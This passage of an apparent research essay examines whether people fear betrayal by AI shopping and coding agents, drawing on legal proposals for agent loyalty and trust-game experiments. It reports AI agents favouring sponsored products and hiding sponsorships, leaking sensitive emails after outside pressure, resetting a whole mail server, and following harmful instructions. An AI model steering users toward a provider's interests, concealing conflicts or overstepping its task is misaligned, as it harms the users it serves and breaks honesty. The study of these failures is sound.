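*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, uses Amazon as an example. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in 2025, can buy products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026, Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which recommends and buys products using the shopper's history. Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers in its app and could steer them toward its advertisers, and it does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others.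 The brief identifies this incentive but does not show that Amazon acts on it.

Several companies may also be involved. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that one firm may train the model, another host it and a third build the agent around it. Outsiders can also influence the agent. In one study the paper cites, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. The company's payoffs do not explain such a failure.

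A company also does not fully control its own agent, so it could mean well and still supply one that does not serve the customer. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 percent of the time.

### One bad purchase, three readings

Suppose someone asks a shopping agent for a suitcase, and it buys a good one for $180 when an equivalent one costs $100. That person is $80 worse off and cannot tell why from the receipt.

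The agent may have made an error, such as missing a discount on the cheaper suitcase. If so, the buyer took a risk on a machine and lost.

The agent may instead have learned the wrong goal. Immorlica and colleagues describe how a system that developers reward for seeming helpful during the conversation may overemphasise a product's surprising features. They construct an example in which a rational user gains nothing from such a system even though everything it tells her is accurate. An agent trained this way might buy the $180 suitcase because its unusual features make the recommendation more impressive.

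The company may instead earn a commission. At 20 percent, the highest rate that Wu and colleagues tested, it would receive $36 from the sale. This case is the closest of the three to the laboratory game because someone gains by letting the buyer down.

If each cause produced bad purchases equally often, p would be the same, and so would the buyer's threshold before counting any loss from betrayal. The way to raise p would still depend on the cause.

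| Reading | Cause | Pattern over many purchases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Error | Bad choices do not favour sponsors | Testing, spending limits, refunds |
| Agent | Learned goal | Bad choices share features that training rewarded | A different training target, less autonomy |
| Company | Commission | Bad choices follow the sponsor | Disclosure, limits on steering, company liability |

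An auditor can separate these causes with an experiment, but not from a single purchase. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so that a model's preference for a particular brand would not be mistaken for a preference for sponsors. An auditor could do the same with suitcases. Errors are harder to distinguish from learned goals, because copies of one agent may all make the same mistake.

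Under the lottery reading, the law can treat the agent as a faulty product and make someone pay for the fault. The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants, which its fellows adopted in 2025, treat these assistants as tools. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, the institute's account of a discussion, reports that the law professor Sophia Tang still saw agent-like features in the rules and thought some of the liability on suppliers might be too heavy. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that current rules give little guidance on who should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong product.

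A refund would also compensate the buyer if the agent's choice came from a learned goal, but the agent would keep making the same kind of choice, and fining it would have no effect. Immorlica and colleagues suggest judging users' satisfaction after users act on the advice instead of during the conversation. For the suitcase, that could mean asking the buyer after her first trip.

### Loyalty as a legal duty

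If the problem is the commission, the remedy resembles the fiduciary rules that require lawyers and some financial advisers to put their clients' interests first. Riedl and Desai (2025) say in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists have given too little thought to this kind of loyalty.

Cheong and colleagues argue that the software itself cannot be a fiduciary. They examine four duties that US law places on human agents, and find that AI agents fall short on all of them:

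- **Loyalty:** the provider's hidden instructions may conflict with the user's interests.
- **Disclosure:** an agent cannot reliably report what it has done or predict what a task will cost. The computing used on the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs.
- **Care:** no profession has set a standard for competent AI agents. One reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.
- **Obedience:** agents miss lawful instructions, follow harmful ones, and cannot reliably tell who is giving them.

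The usual means of enforcement are missing too. The law keeps human agents loyal by threatening their money, reputations and freedom. Noam Kolt similarly doubts in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that fines or social sanctions could work on an AI agent. Cheong and colleagues add that complete loyalty to the user could be dangerous, because a completely loyal agent would ignore its provider's safety rules whenever the user wanted.

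Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore place the duty on developers and deployers, which have assets that a court can reach. They would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and avoid steering users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests. They would need the user's consent to use data for anything beyond the user's task, and again before certain high-stakes actions. US common law probably does not already impose such a duty, because it expects the principal to control the agent directly, so Congress would have to create it.

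The proposal would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so it would not cover the suitcase example at first. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 would reach further, prohibiting agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense.

Cheong and colleagues want companies to say plainly that their agents are not fiduciaries, which they could do without a new law. Genasci Smith and colleagues also favour disclosure but doubt it is enough, since a user may never see the options her agent rejected. The agent may also fail to disclose a sponsorship. When models in Wu and colleagues' tests brought up a sponsored flight the user had not asked about, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average.

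*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a thirty-token user prompt asking for a table removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, though it did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. But the suitcase buyer delegated partly to avoid comparing suitcases, and an agent that completes the purchase alone may never show her a table.

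The buyer is also unlikely to sue over $80, even if she finds out. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect most breaches to be small and invisible, so they do not want to leave enforcement to private lawsuits. Companies that depend on repeat customers may have reason to behave well, but only if customers can detect bad choices. Cheong and colleagues propose logs that record when a provider's rules or incentives override the user's goals, and suggest shifting the burden of proof to the company when it controls the evidence. The buyer would then not have to prove whether she lost her $80 to an error, a learned goal or a commission.

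## Betrayal aversion between people

The suitcase buyer may resent losing $80 to a commission more than losing it to an error, because somebody gained by letting her down. Betrayal aversion is this extra dislike of losing through a breach of trust, and b measures it in the delegation threshold. Economists have tested for it mainly in games between people, and they disagree about whether it exists.

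Several other attitudes can stop people from trusting a stranger:

- Risk aversion is a preference for a sure payoff over a gamble with the same average.
- Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain.
- Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones.
- Inequality aversion is a dislike of outcomes that leave one person with much more than another.

Any of these could explain why a trustor keeps the sure $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's binary trust game. If she trusts, she may end up with $8 while a stranger takes $22, and she does not know the odds. She may also expect strangers to be selfish. We can therefore infer very little about b from a refusal to trust.

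### The minimum acceptable probability

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked trustors for a threshold instead of a yes or no. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The trustor sees the payoffs and states the lowest share of trustworthy trustees at which she would trust. This is her minimum acceptable probability, or MAP.
2. Each trustee, who knows nothing about the MAP, states which split they would choose if the trustor trusts.
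3. The experimenters work out what share of the trustees in the session chose the equal split.
4. If that share is at least as high as the trustor's MAP, she trusts, and her own trustee's answer decides the payoffs. If it is lower, both players get $10.

The trustor does best by answering honestly. Suppose the lowest chance she would accept is 40 percent. If she writes 60 and the share turns out to be 50, she misses a gamble she wanted. If she writes 20 and the share is 29, she has to take a gamble she didn't want. Her answer cannot change the share, so she gains nothing by asking for more than she needs. In principle, a pessimist and an optimist about strangers should write the same number if they have the same tastes.

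Other subjects answered the same question about two lotteries. In the first, called the decision problem, a random draw gave the subject $15 or $8, and nobody else was involved. In the second, the risky dictator game, the draw also paid a passive second person what a trustee would have received. The experimenters ran the trust game first and used its share of trustworthy trustees, 29 percent, as the odds in both lotteries. They told the lottery subjects only that the odds were already fixed, not where they came from.

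Comparing the average MAPs separates the motives:

- The MAP in the solo lottery, minus the break-even probability of 2/7, measures aversion to the risk itself.
- The difference between the two lotteries measures concern about the other person's payoff.
- The MAP in the trust game, minus the MAP in the lottery with a second person, measures betrayal aversion.

The last comparison holds both players' payoffs fixed and changes only whether a person or a random draw picks the outcome. Attitudes to risk, losses and inequality should therefore cancel out. Attitudes to ambiguity are harder to cancel, and the main criticism of the method starts from this problem.

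### Results from six countries

The 2004 study had 145 participants, all students in the Boston area. The average MAP was 54 percent in the trust game, 32 percent in the lottery with a second person and 37 percent in the solo lottery. Trustors therefore wanted the chance of the good outcome to be 22 percentage points higher when a person decided it than when the two-person lottery did.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) added 688 students from Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. They scaled the payoffs to student research assistants' pay in each country. Each student played only one game, because people in pilot studies had anchored on whichever game came first.

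The MAPs also give an estimate of b. Set the utility of the good outcome at 1 and of the bad outcome at 0. The MAP in the lottery, s, is then the utility of the sure payoff. In the trust game, the bad outcome has utility −b, and the trustor is indifferent when MAP − (1 − MAP)b = s. Solving for b gives

- b = (MAP − s)/(1 − MAP)

For the Americans, b is 0.22/0.46, or 0.48 of the distance between the good and bad outcomes. Those outcomes are 7 points apart, so betrayal felt about as bad as losing another 3.3 points.

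| Country | MAP, trust game | MAP, lottery with second person | Trustworthy trustees | Implied b, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 51% | 43% | 35% | 1.1 |
| China | 58% | 49% | 29% | 1.5 |
| Oman | 72% | 47% | 32% | 6.3 |
| Switzerland | 51% | 40% | 28% | 1.6 |
| Turkey | 49% | 33% | 46% | 2.2 |
| United States | 54% | 32% | 29% | 3.3 |
| All | 55% | 40% | – | 2.3 |

A betrayed trustor ends up 2 points below the sure payoff, so by this estimate the average subject minded the betrayal slightly more than the loss. The figures in points are rough because they come from applying the formula to group averages and treating every point as equally valuable, which cannot be quite right for people who dislike risk.

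The gap between the trust game and the lottery is positive in every country, but in Brazil and China it could easily be due to chance, and in Switzerland the evidence is borderline. Women asked for better odds than men in all three games, though the gap was almost the same for both sexes. The small Brazilian gap is a little surprising, since surveys consistently rank Brazilians among the least trusting people in the world. Bohnet and colleagues point out that Brazilians may just expect less of strangers, which the MAP does not measure.

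High thresholds can lower trustors' expected earnings. In Turkey, 46 percent of trustees chose the equal split, so trusting was worth 11.2 points on average, compared with a sure 10 for not trusting. Yet at least half of the Turkish trustors set a threshold of 50 percent or more.

### Is it betrayal that people dislike?

A gap between the two MAPs shows that people treat a human decision differently from a random draw, but betrayal aversion is not the only possible reason. Bohnet and Zeckhauser note that a trustor might instead dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger, putting the stranger in an awkward position, or owing her gain to somebody's kindness. They prefer the betrayal explanation partly because employers in similar experiments pay to punish workers who take a high wage and then shirk.

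In *What you don't know won't hurt you*, Aimone and Houser (2012) tested for betrayal aversion by varying whether trustors could learn that their partner had betrayed them, while holding the probability of betrayal fixed. Trustors invested about a third less when they might find out. Someone who only disliked giving up control, or losing money, would have little reason to care whether they could find out.

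In *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, Butler and Miller (2015) varied what the trustee could intend. They recruited 158 undergraduates at Bocconi University in Milan as trustors and used the original payoffs in euros. In three of their four versions, one of 17 cells determined the outcome, and each cell held either the equal split or the larger share for the trustee.

| How the outcome is chosen | Average MAP |
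|---|---|
| Trustee chooses the split directly | 54% |
| Trustee picks a cell without knowing there is a game | 50% |
| Random device picks a cell | 47% |
| Trustee knows the stakes but cannot see what the cells hold | 37% |

The MAP was lowest in the version where the trustee wanted the larger share but had to pick blindly. If people mainly disliked handing control to another human, all three versions with a human choice should have had high MAPs. Butler and Miller conclude that intentions matter more than control.

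However, the researchers had expected the blind trustee to seem worse than the random device, and their explanation for the opposite result, that trustors enjoy the thought of a rival picking badly, is speculative. If bad intentions caused the whole effect, there should be a large difference between a trustee who chooses knowingly and one who has no idea there is a game. The difference is only 4 points, which could be chance. Even the basic gap of 7 points is statistically significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test.

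Humphrey and Mondorf reached the opposite conclusion in 2014. In their experiment, the other player guessed whether the trustor's birth year was odd or even, and the outcome depended on whether the guess was correct. Trustors disliked this as much as a deliberate choice. Butler and Miller object that trustors may have thought a student could guess a fellow student's birth year better than chance, in which case they could still have seen the outcome as partly intentional.

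The most recent attempt, *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* (2026), is a preprint from Sun Yat-sen University that the journal eLife published alongside peer reviews. Participants repeatedly chose between keeping a small sum and taking a gamble that would either double it or halve it. Chance decided the outcome in one task, while in the other a partner supposedly decided it and took the missing half if the gamble failed. Participants accepted fewer gambles with a partner. The researchers fitted a model with separate terms for losing money and for betrayal, and concluded that betrayal put people off more. They also recorded brain activity and argued that betrayal registers earlier than loss.

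The reviewers found the behavioural difference credible but doubted most of the rest:

- The betrayal term appeared to be zero for about half of the participants.
- The preferred model fitted the data barely better than its rivals.
- The partner's gain differed between the tasks, so the "betrayal" term could also reflect inequality aversion.
- The partners were fictitious, and six participants said they had suspected as much.
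- The researchers had not preregistered the study, although their model had many adjustable parts.

In reply, the researchers promised to simplify the model and make more cautious claims. For now, the preprint adds little evidence for b beyond another example of people accepting fewer gambles when a person seems to decide the outcome.

### People who trust against the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2012), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found roughly the reverse. They gave each of 75 Cornell students $5 and asked for two decisions. In one, the student could hand the money to a stranger, who would receive $20 and either return $10 or keep everything. In the other, the student could bet the $5 on drawing a white ball from an urn, for $10 or nothing. The experimenters told students the chance of success, which was the same in both decisions. They could state it truthfully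 because they had sorted earlier trustees' answers into two pools, one in which 80 percent returned the money and another in which 46 percent did.

| Stated chance of getting $10 | Trusted the stranger | Bet on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54.3% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 70.0% | 77.5% |

With a 46 percent chance of success, betting on an urn and trusting a stranger both return $4.60 on average for a $5 stake. Most students refused the bet but trusted the stranger. At 80 percent, the two decisions did not differ reliably. Better odds raised betting by 49 percentage points but trusting by only 16, so the students hardly treated trust as a gamble.

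Fetchenhauer and Dunning call this principled trustfulness. They accept that people hate betrayal and avoid risking it when they can. But they argue that when people must decide whether to trust a particular person, they dislike signalling distrust even more, although that person will never know who they are. In a related experiment, more than 60 percent of participants trusted when they already had a partner, compared with about 35 percent when they would get a partner only if they handed over the money.

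On this account, the MAP question produces betrayal aversion because people answer it as volunteers. They state the terms on which they would enter a trust game with someone from a pool, and no particular person is waiting for their answer.

Generosity is another possible explanation, because trustees who were not trusted got nothing in the Cornell study but $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's. Fetchenhauer and Dunning think this plausible but cite evidence against it. In one of their group's experiments, helping a stranger made little difference unless the stranger also made the decision. In that experiment, 25 percent of people bet on a coin flip and 28 percent bet on one that paid a stranger the same amounts as the trust game, whereas 57 percent trusted a stranger.

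The result also holds in larger samples. In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) ran two laboratory studies with 841 participants in total. They varied the payoffs and made sure people saw the same chance of winning in the trust game and the lottery. Neither study showed betrayal aversion, and participants again risked their money more readily on a person than on a lottery.

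### Whether the MAP question creates the gap

*Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2020) identifies a problem with the timing of the MAP method. A subject states her threshold before she learns the actual share of trustworthy trustees. The original argument treats this as a separate choice for each possible share, so her guess about the share cannot affect her threshold. This holds if she maximises expected utility, as economic theory assumes, but many people do not. They may see one large gamble with unknown odds, in which case their guesses and their attitude to ambiguity both affect their thresholds. Subjects in the trust game and in the lottery have different grounds for guessing, so their MAPs could differ even if they were not averse to betrayal.

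Li and colleagues then measured attitudes to ambiguity directly among 248 students in Rotterdam. Each student bet on which of three events would happen. The events were letters on a card from an unknown deck for one group, snacks a partner might choose for another, and ways a partner might split money in a trust game for the last. For each event and each pair of events, the experimenters found the known chance of winning €15 that the student considered as good as the bet.

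Someone indifferent to ambiguity would average 1/3 for single events and 2/3 for pairs. These add up to 1, so any shortfall from 1 measures ambiguity aversion. The card group averaged about 0.33 and 0.60, a shortfall of 0.07. The shortfall was 0.01 for snacks and −0.05 for splits, neither reliably different from zero. Students were warier of an unknown deck than of an unknown person, whether or not the person could betray anyone.

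This is good evidence against a special dislike of uncertainty about betrayal, but it is weaker evidence against b itself. The students were making side bets, one of which paid €15 if the partner turned out to be selfish. A dislike of betrayal that people feel only when someone betrays their own trust might not show up in these bets.

In *Group identity and betrayal*, Polipciuc (2022) kept the MAP question but removed the difference in guesses by telling lottery subjects at Maastricht University that a computer would draw from outcomes identical to the trustees' real decisions. About a month into the academic year, the average MAP was 61 percent in the trust game and 53 percent in the lottery, a difference of borderline significance. Seven months later, the averages were 58 and 62 percent. The gap had vanished mostly because subjects demanded better odds in the lottery, a change that is hard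 to explain by people getting used to the risk of betrayal.

Neither round is strong evidence. The first includes only 65 of 173 trustors and lottery subjects, because the rest had misunderstood the instructions. The second includes 93. Participants were paid with a small chance of winning a €100 voucher. Poor comprehension is a concern for the method as a whole, since Polipciuc notes that at most 40 percent of first movers in an earlier study by Quercia answered similar test questions correctly on the first attempt. But Quercia also found betrayal aversion with a simpler list of choices, so confusion alone probably does not produce it.

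Polipciuc also reviews the other studies and finds that betrayal aversion played no significant role in most experiments where both groups faced the same odds and were told so. The exceptions are Aimone and Houser's experiment and one that Polipciuc ran with Martin Strobel, which found a gap in the trust game but none when the two players' interests coincided. The second exception shares data with the first Maastricht round, so it is not independent of that round.

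### How much weight b can bear

Applying the same formula to each experiment that used MAPs puts the estimates of b on one scale, as a fraction of the difference between the good and bad outcomes.

| Experiment | MAP, trust game | MAP, lottery with second person | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 54% | 32% | 0.48 |
| Six countries, including Boston | 55% | 40% | 0.33 |
| Milan | 54% | 47% | 0.15 |
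| Maastricht, first round | 61% | 53% | 0.22 |
| Maastricht, seven months later | 58% | 62% | −0.09 |

The original study produced the largest estimate of the five. Without the Boston subjects, the six-country gap shrinks from 15 points to about 13, and b falls to about 0.3. People in several countries ask for better odds from a person than from a random draw when an experimenter puts the question in this form. It is much less certain that they do so because they dislike being betrayed. Aimone and Houser's result is the best evidence for that explanation, because they changed only what trustors might find out.

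Some of the disagreement may come from the different odds the experiments used. Li and colleagues found that people respond less to differences in likelihood when the uncertainty concerns another person's trustworthiness. People who respond this way would rather bet on a person when success is unlikely and on a random device when it is likely. That fits the Cornell students, who favoured the stranger at 46 percent but not at 80. It also fits an experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, cited by Polipciuc, in which betrayal aversion seemed to matter only when trustors were extremely confident in their trustees. It does not explain the MAP gaps, which appear at middling odds.

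The form of the decision probably matters too. A firm that writes a rule about which contractors may work unsupervised sets its terms in advance, as a subject does when stating a MAP. A manager whose new colleague asks to work unsupervised is closer to the Cornell students, and may agree at worse odds than she would accept from a lottery.

None of these experiments shows how b changes with the stakes, because a betrayed trustor never lost more than a few dollars. Suppose the developer who stands to gain one hour or lose ten is deciding whether to give the job to a human contractor. If betrayal is as bad for her as losing a few dollars, whatever the job, her threshold of 0.909 barely changes. If it is as bad as losing a third of the difference between the good and bad outcomes, as in the six-country average, the threshold rises to 0.932, and she turns away a contractor who succeeds 92 times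 in 100.

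## Betrayal aversion toward machines

If that developer gave the job to an AI agent instead of a contractor, and did not feel that a machine could betray her, her threshold would stay at 0.909. She would then accept an agent that succeeds 92 times in 100 but refuse a contractor with the same record. Researchers have tested whether people treat trading programs, robots, air bags and chatbots this way, but have not yet tested the kind of agent that developers now use.

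### A financial adviser with a conflict of interest

The most direct test is *Till Tech Do Us Part* by Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025), published in *Management Science*. Kormylo's dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), contains an earlier version that describes the design in detail. The researchers recruited 275 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a trading game during a Zoom call. Each player started with points worth $5. In each of the 40 paid rounds, players either chose how many points to put into a risky asset or let an adviser choose for them. The market was either good or bad, with a 35 percent chance of switching each round.

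Some players had a human adviser, an MBA student the experimenter introduced on the call as Brandon. The others had an algorithm, shown on screen as a graphic. The advice was identical, because Brandon only submitted what the algorithm calculated. The algorithm used past price changes to estimate the probability that the market was good. In a trial comparison, it earned 65 percent more than people did on their own, and players knew that those who used the adviser had earned more on average. In the first ten rounds, players used their adviser a little over half the time, whether it was Brandon or the algorithm.

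Two thirds of the players then read a warning. The error group read that there was a small chance the adviser would make an accidental mistake, and the betrayal group read that there was a small chance it would deliberately over-invest without being confident that the market was good. Neither risk lowered the adviser's expected return, so a player who cared only about average earnings had no reason to stop using it. The table shows how often players used the adviser in the remaining 30 rounds.

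| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% (42 players) | 40.6% (47 players) |
| Accidental error | 45.2% (42 players) | 48.9% (51 players) |
| Betrayal | 29.1% (47 players) | 46.2% (46 players) |

The betrayal warning cut the use of Brandon by 16 percentage points, while the error warning made no difference. Players who had read that Brandon might over-invest also rated their concern about feeling betrayed 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale. The same warning about the algorithm did not reduce its use or raise concern about feeling betrayed.

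The published abstract concludes that people showed no betrayal aversion toward algorithms, which is slightly stronger than the data support. Use of the algorithm rose by almost 6 points, but with so few players in each group, that rise could be due to chance, and the true effect could even be a fall. A rough calculation from the reported significance level suggests that the fall could plausibly be as large as about 8 points, half the effect on Brandon. Use of the algorithm also seemed to dip just after the betrayal warning and recover within ten rounds, but the evidence for this is weak because the average effect over those rounds was less than one point in Kormylo's regression.

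A second experiment, with 123 students at Virginia Tech and a different human adviser, produced the same pattern. The betrayal warning lowered use of the human adviser by 12 points and raised use of the algorithm by 8. Either change alone could be due to chance, but the difference between them probably is not (p = 0.026). The laboratory forbids deceiving participants, so the students had good reason to believe the warning.

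The person and the program also differed in how much contact they had with players. Players had seen Brandon on a call, professionally dressed, and Kormylo suggests that this may have raised both their trust in him and their fear of betrayal. Aversion might have been weaker toward a human adviser they had never seen and stronger toward an AI system that chatted with them.

It is also unclear whether players thought the algorithm could betray them. They saw an on-screen reminder that it would "occasionally over-invest", which suggests a motive in Brandon's case but sounds more like a fault in a program. No company collected a commission through the algorithm, as one might through a shopping agent. Players may have been willing to accept a self-interested algorithm, or they may not have seen whose interest it could be serving.

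### Machines that copy human choices

Another way to isolate betrayal is to replace the human trustee with a machine that reproduces human choices with the same probabilities. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) used this design and found that the replacement did not change trustors' beliefs about what the trustee would do, or their attitudes to ambiguity. This addresses the main objection to the MAP experiments. With these beliefs and attitudes controlled for, participants still trusted humans less than the machine. Facial-expression software also detected more anger toward human trustees while participants were still deciding, before anyone could have let them down.

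An earlier paper, *Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018), found no difference between trust in humans and trust in robots. In the experiment, 387 people, mostly undergraduates, played the investment game. The "robots" were programs that returned an amount picked at random from the amounts human trustees had returned for the same transfer. In one version, the robot's share of the money went to a person who made no decisions.

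| Trustee | Average sent, out of $10 | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $6.01 | 13% |
| Robot | $6.11 | 7% |
| Robot playing for a person | $6.18 | 5% |

Comparing the first and last rows gives the fairest test of betrayal aversion. In both, a person benefits from the money, so generosity should matter equally, but only in the first does a person decide how much to return. The average amounts sent differ by 17 cents. The sample was too small to rule out a true difference of about a dollar, and the larger share of people who sent a human nothing could also be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little support for an aversion to human betrayal, though it doesn't exclude a modest one.

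Afterwards, investors' anger rose more steeply with their losses when a human had kept the money than when a robot had. Their gratitude also depended more on the amount returned when a human had returned it. Yet the extra anger apparently did not deter them from investing in humans. In the trust model, b raises the threshold only if the trustor anticipates the feeling, and these investors may not have anticipated it. Schniter and colleagues suggest that people may keep dealing with an unreliable robot for longer because they are less angry with it.

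### Air bags and vaccines

Kormylo and colleagues had expected people to be averse to betrayal by an algorithm, partly because of research on safety products. In a 2003 study by Koehler and Gershoff, which Kormylo describes, participants chose between two air bags. A driver in a serious crash had a 2 percent chance of dying with the first and a 1 percent chance with the second, but the second also had a 0.01 percent chance of killing a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only 32.6 percent of participants chose the second air bag.

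In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers would die with the first air bag and 101 with the second, including one killed by the air bag itself. Anyone who understood those numbers and still chose the first must have considered a death caused by the air bag more than 100 times as bad as an ordinary crash death. Koehler and Gershoff found similar preferences for smoke alarms and vaccines.

*Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) explains that a safety product "betrays" people when it causes the harm it should prevent. In five further studies, people chose the safer option more often when something weakened their emotional reaction, such as seeing positive images or choosing for somebody else. Showing the risks visually had the same effect, which suggests that some people had not grasped how small a 0.01 percent chance is. If so, betrayal aversion does not explain all of the original result.

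People mind betrayal by air bags, which have no intentions, so a lack of intention alone cannot explain why players did not mind betrayal by the trading algorithm. Kormylo suggests that people may react differently when their physical safety is at risk. The duty to protect may also matter, since an air bag that kills a driver does the opposite of its job, while a trading program that over-invests only does its job badly. Consistent with this, the 2003 study also found that people judged treason more severely when a member of the military committed it.

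This reasoning leads to a prediction about AI agents that these experiments did not test. People should feel more betrayed by an agent that erases the backups it was meant to protect than by a shopping agent that overpays for a suitcase. They might then demand better odds from the backup agent, even if the possible losses were equal.

### When an AI seems to act for itself

Air bags do not plan anything, but AI agents do, and people may find it easier to feel betrayed by something that seems to make its own decisions. Vanneste and Puranam develop this idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*. Perceived agency is the degree to which a system seems able to think, plan and act. They argue that it affects trust in three ways:

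- A more agentic AI seems more capable, which raises the user's estimate of p.
- The user's judgment of the AI matters more, and her judgment of its designer matters less.
- A violation of trust by the AI would feel more like betrayal, which raises b.

The first effect increases trust and the third reduces it, so making an AI seem more agentic could do either. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, for example, someone who does not mind betrayal needs at least a 29 percent chance that the trustee will choose the equal split in order to trust. Suppose she puts a plain program's chance at 40 percent, so she trusts it. Its designers then give it a name and a voice, and she raises her estimate to 45 percent. But if betrayal by the new version would feel as bad as losing another $3, her threshold rises to 50 percent and she no longer trusts the program.

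Vanneste and Puranam suggest in INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* that designers could use this effect deliberately. They could make a useful system seem less agentic if fear of betrayal puts people off using it, or make a system seem more agentic if people rely on it too much.

A large experiment found no such effect on trust, though it did not test the theory directly. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat for a few minutes with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Some versions of the chatbot had a human name, used emojis and varied their response speed, and some were warmer and asked friendly questions. Participants then played a trust game, choosing how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI, which the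 instructions described as maximising its own points.

People rated the version with both sets of features 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version on a five-point scale. They also sent it more messages but entrusted it with practically the same number of points. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small differences. The effect on reported trust seemed to vary by country. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of them. However, each version had only about 100 participants per country, and these results come from answers to questions rather than points entrusted in the game.

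If the only effect of seeming more human were to make betrayal feel worse, people should have entrusted fewer points. But warmth might have increased trust enough to cancel that effect. The humanlike features may also have barely changed perceived agency, since a chatbot can seem friendly without seeming to plan anything. Participants rated the humanlike versions as no more intelligent, competent or conscious than the plain one.

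*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying agency itself, though with only 30 participants. Each person played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents. In this game, each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The researchers described the opponents as a human, a rule-based program and a large language model, but all three were the same language model. Most participants (83.3 percent) condemned betrayal by the supposed language model more than betrayal by the supposed rule-based program, and they mentioned its apparent intentions. This fits the theory's third claim, although condemning a betrayal more strongly does not necessarily mean being less willing to risk one.

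An experiment with current agents would need to measure perceived agency separately from warmth. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) does this by asking mock jurors how far AI systems can plan and exercise self-control, with separate questions about pain and pleasure. Participants would also need to know the odds, have something real to lose, and know whether a company profits if the agent lets them down.

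Experiments of this kind are still rare. Studies of trust in AI usually use questionnaires rather than the trust game, according to *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026). *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 under the headings of privacy, transparency, accountability, fairness and efficiency, but has no heading for betrayal.

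### A costly bias or a useful guard

If people are less averse to betrayal by machines, they should accept more good bets. In the trading game, Brandon's self-interested choices did not lower the average return, so avoiding him gave players no protection. Kormylo estimates that players who read the betrayal warning about him earned $2.15, or about a fifth, less than those who read no warning. That figure is uncertain because players who read the error warning also earned $1.50 less, even though they used Brandon just as often. But the air bag study also suggests that people turn down good bets to avoid betrayal, and Kormylo cites an experiment by Birnberg and Zhang in which some managers spent more on preventing betrayal than they could have lost from it. Kormylo concludes that financial firms could get more customers to take good advice by giving algorithms a larger role.

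Not everyone considers the aversion a mistake. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) accept the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that people often rely on moral rules of thumb, but disagree with him about situations with a risk of betrayal.

One argument for keeping the aversion is that people seldom know p as precisely as subjects in an experiment do. Suppose the developer believes that her agent succeeds 92 times in 100, but her aversion raises her threshold to 0.932, so she doesn't delegate. If she is right about the agent, she misses an average gain of 7.2 minutes per job. If it actually succeeds only 90 times in 100, she avoids an average loss of 6 minutes per job. The aversion works as a safety margin, which is useful if she tends to overestimate the agent.

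The margin is crude, though, because it also rules out trustees whose records she knows well. She could protect herself more precisely by lowering her estimate of p whenever she learns that an agent's supplier earns commissions. This would catch the suspicious cases without making her refuse an agent that has only made a few mistakes.

But betrayal aversion may also change how trustees behave, which a trustor's private caution cannot do. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) used a trust game in which the trustor could take $5 for each player or trust the other player. The trustee then chose between $15 each and a split of $2 for the trustor and $28 for the trustee. In some versions, the trustor's outcome was drawn at random from all the trustees' decisions, so trustors never learned what their own partner had chosen.

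When trustees did not know that the draw hid their choices, 66.3 percent took the larger share, compared with 85.3 percent when everyone knew. The share of trustworthy trustees therefore fell from 33.7 to 14.7 percent, below the 3/13, or about 23 percent, at which a trustor breaks even. The average payoff from trusting fell from $6.38 to $3.91, against a safe $5, and the share of trustors who took the risk fell from 92 to 58.8 percent.

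Players played the game once and anonymously, and nobody could punish a trustee. Aimone and Houser conclude that some trustees chose not to betray their partner because they cared about the pain the partner would feel on finding out. However, trustors and trustees sat in the same room and heard both sets of instructions only when everyone knew about the draw, and this difference may also have affected their choices.

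### Who would respond to the anger

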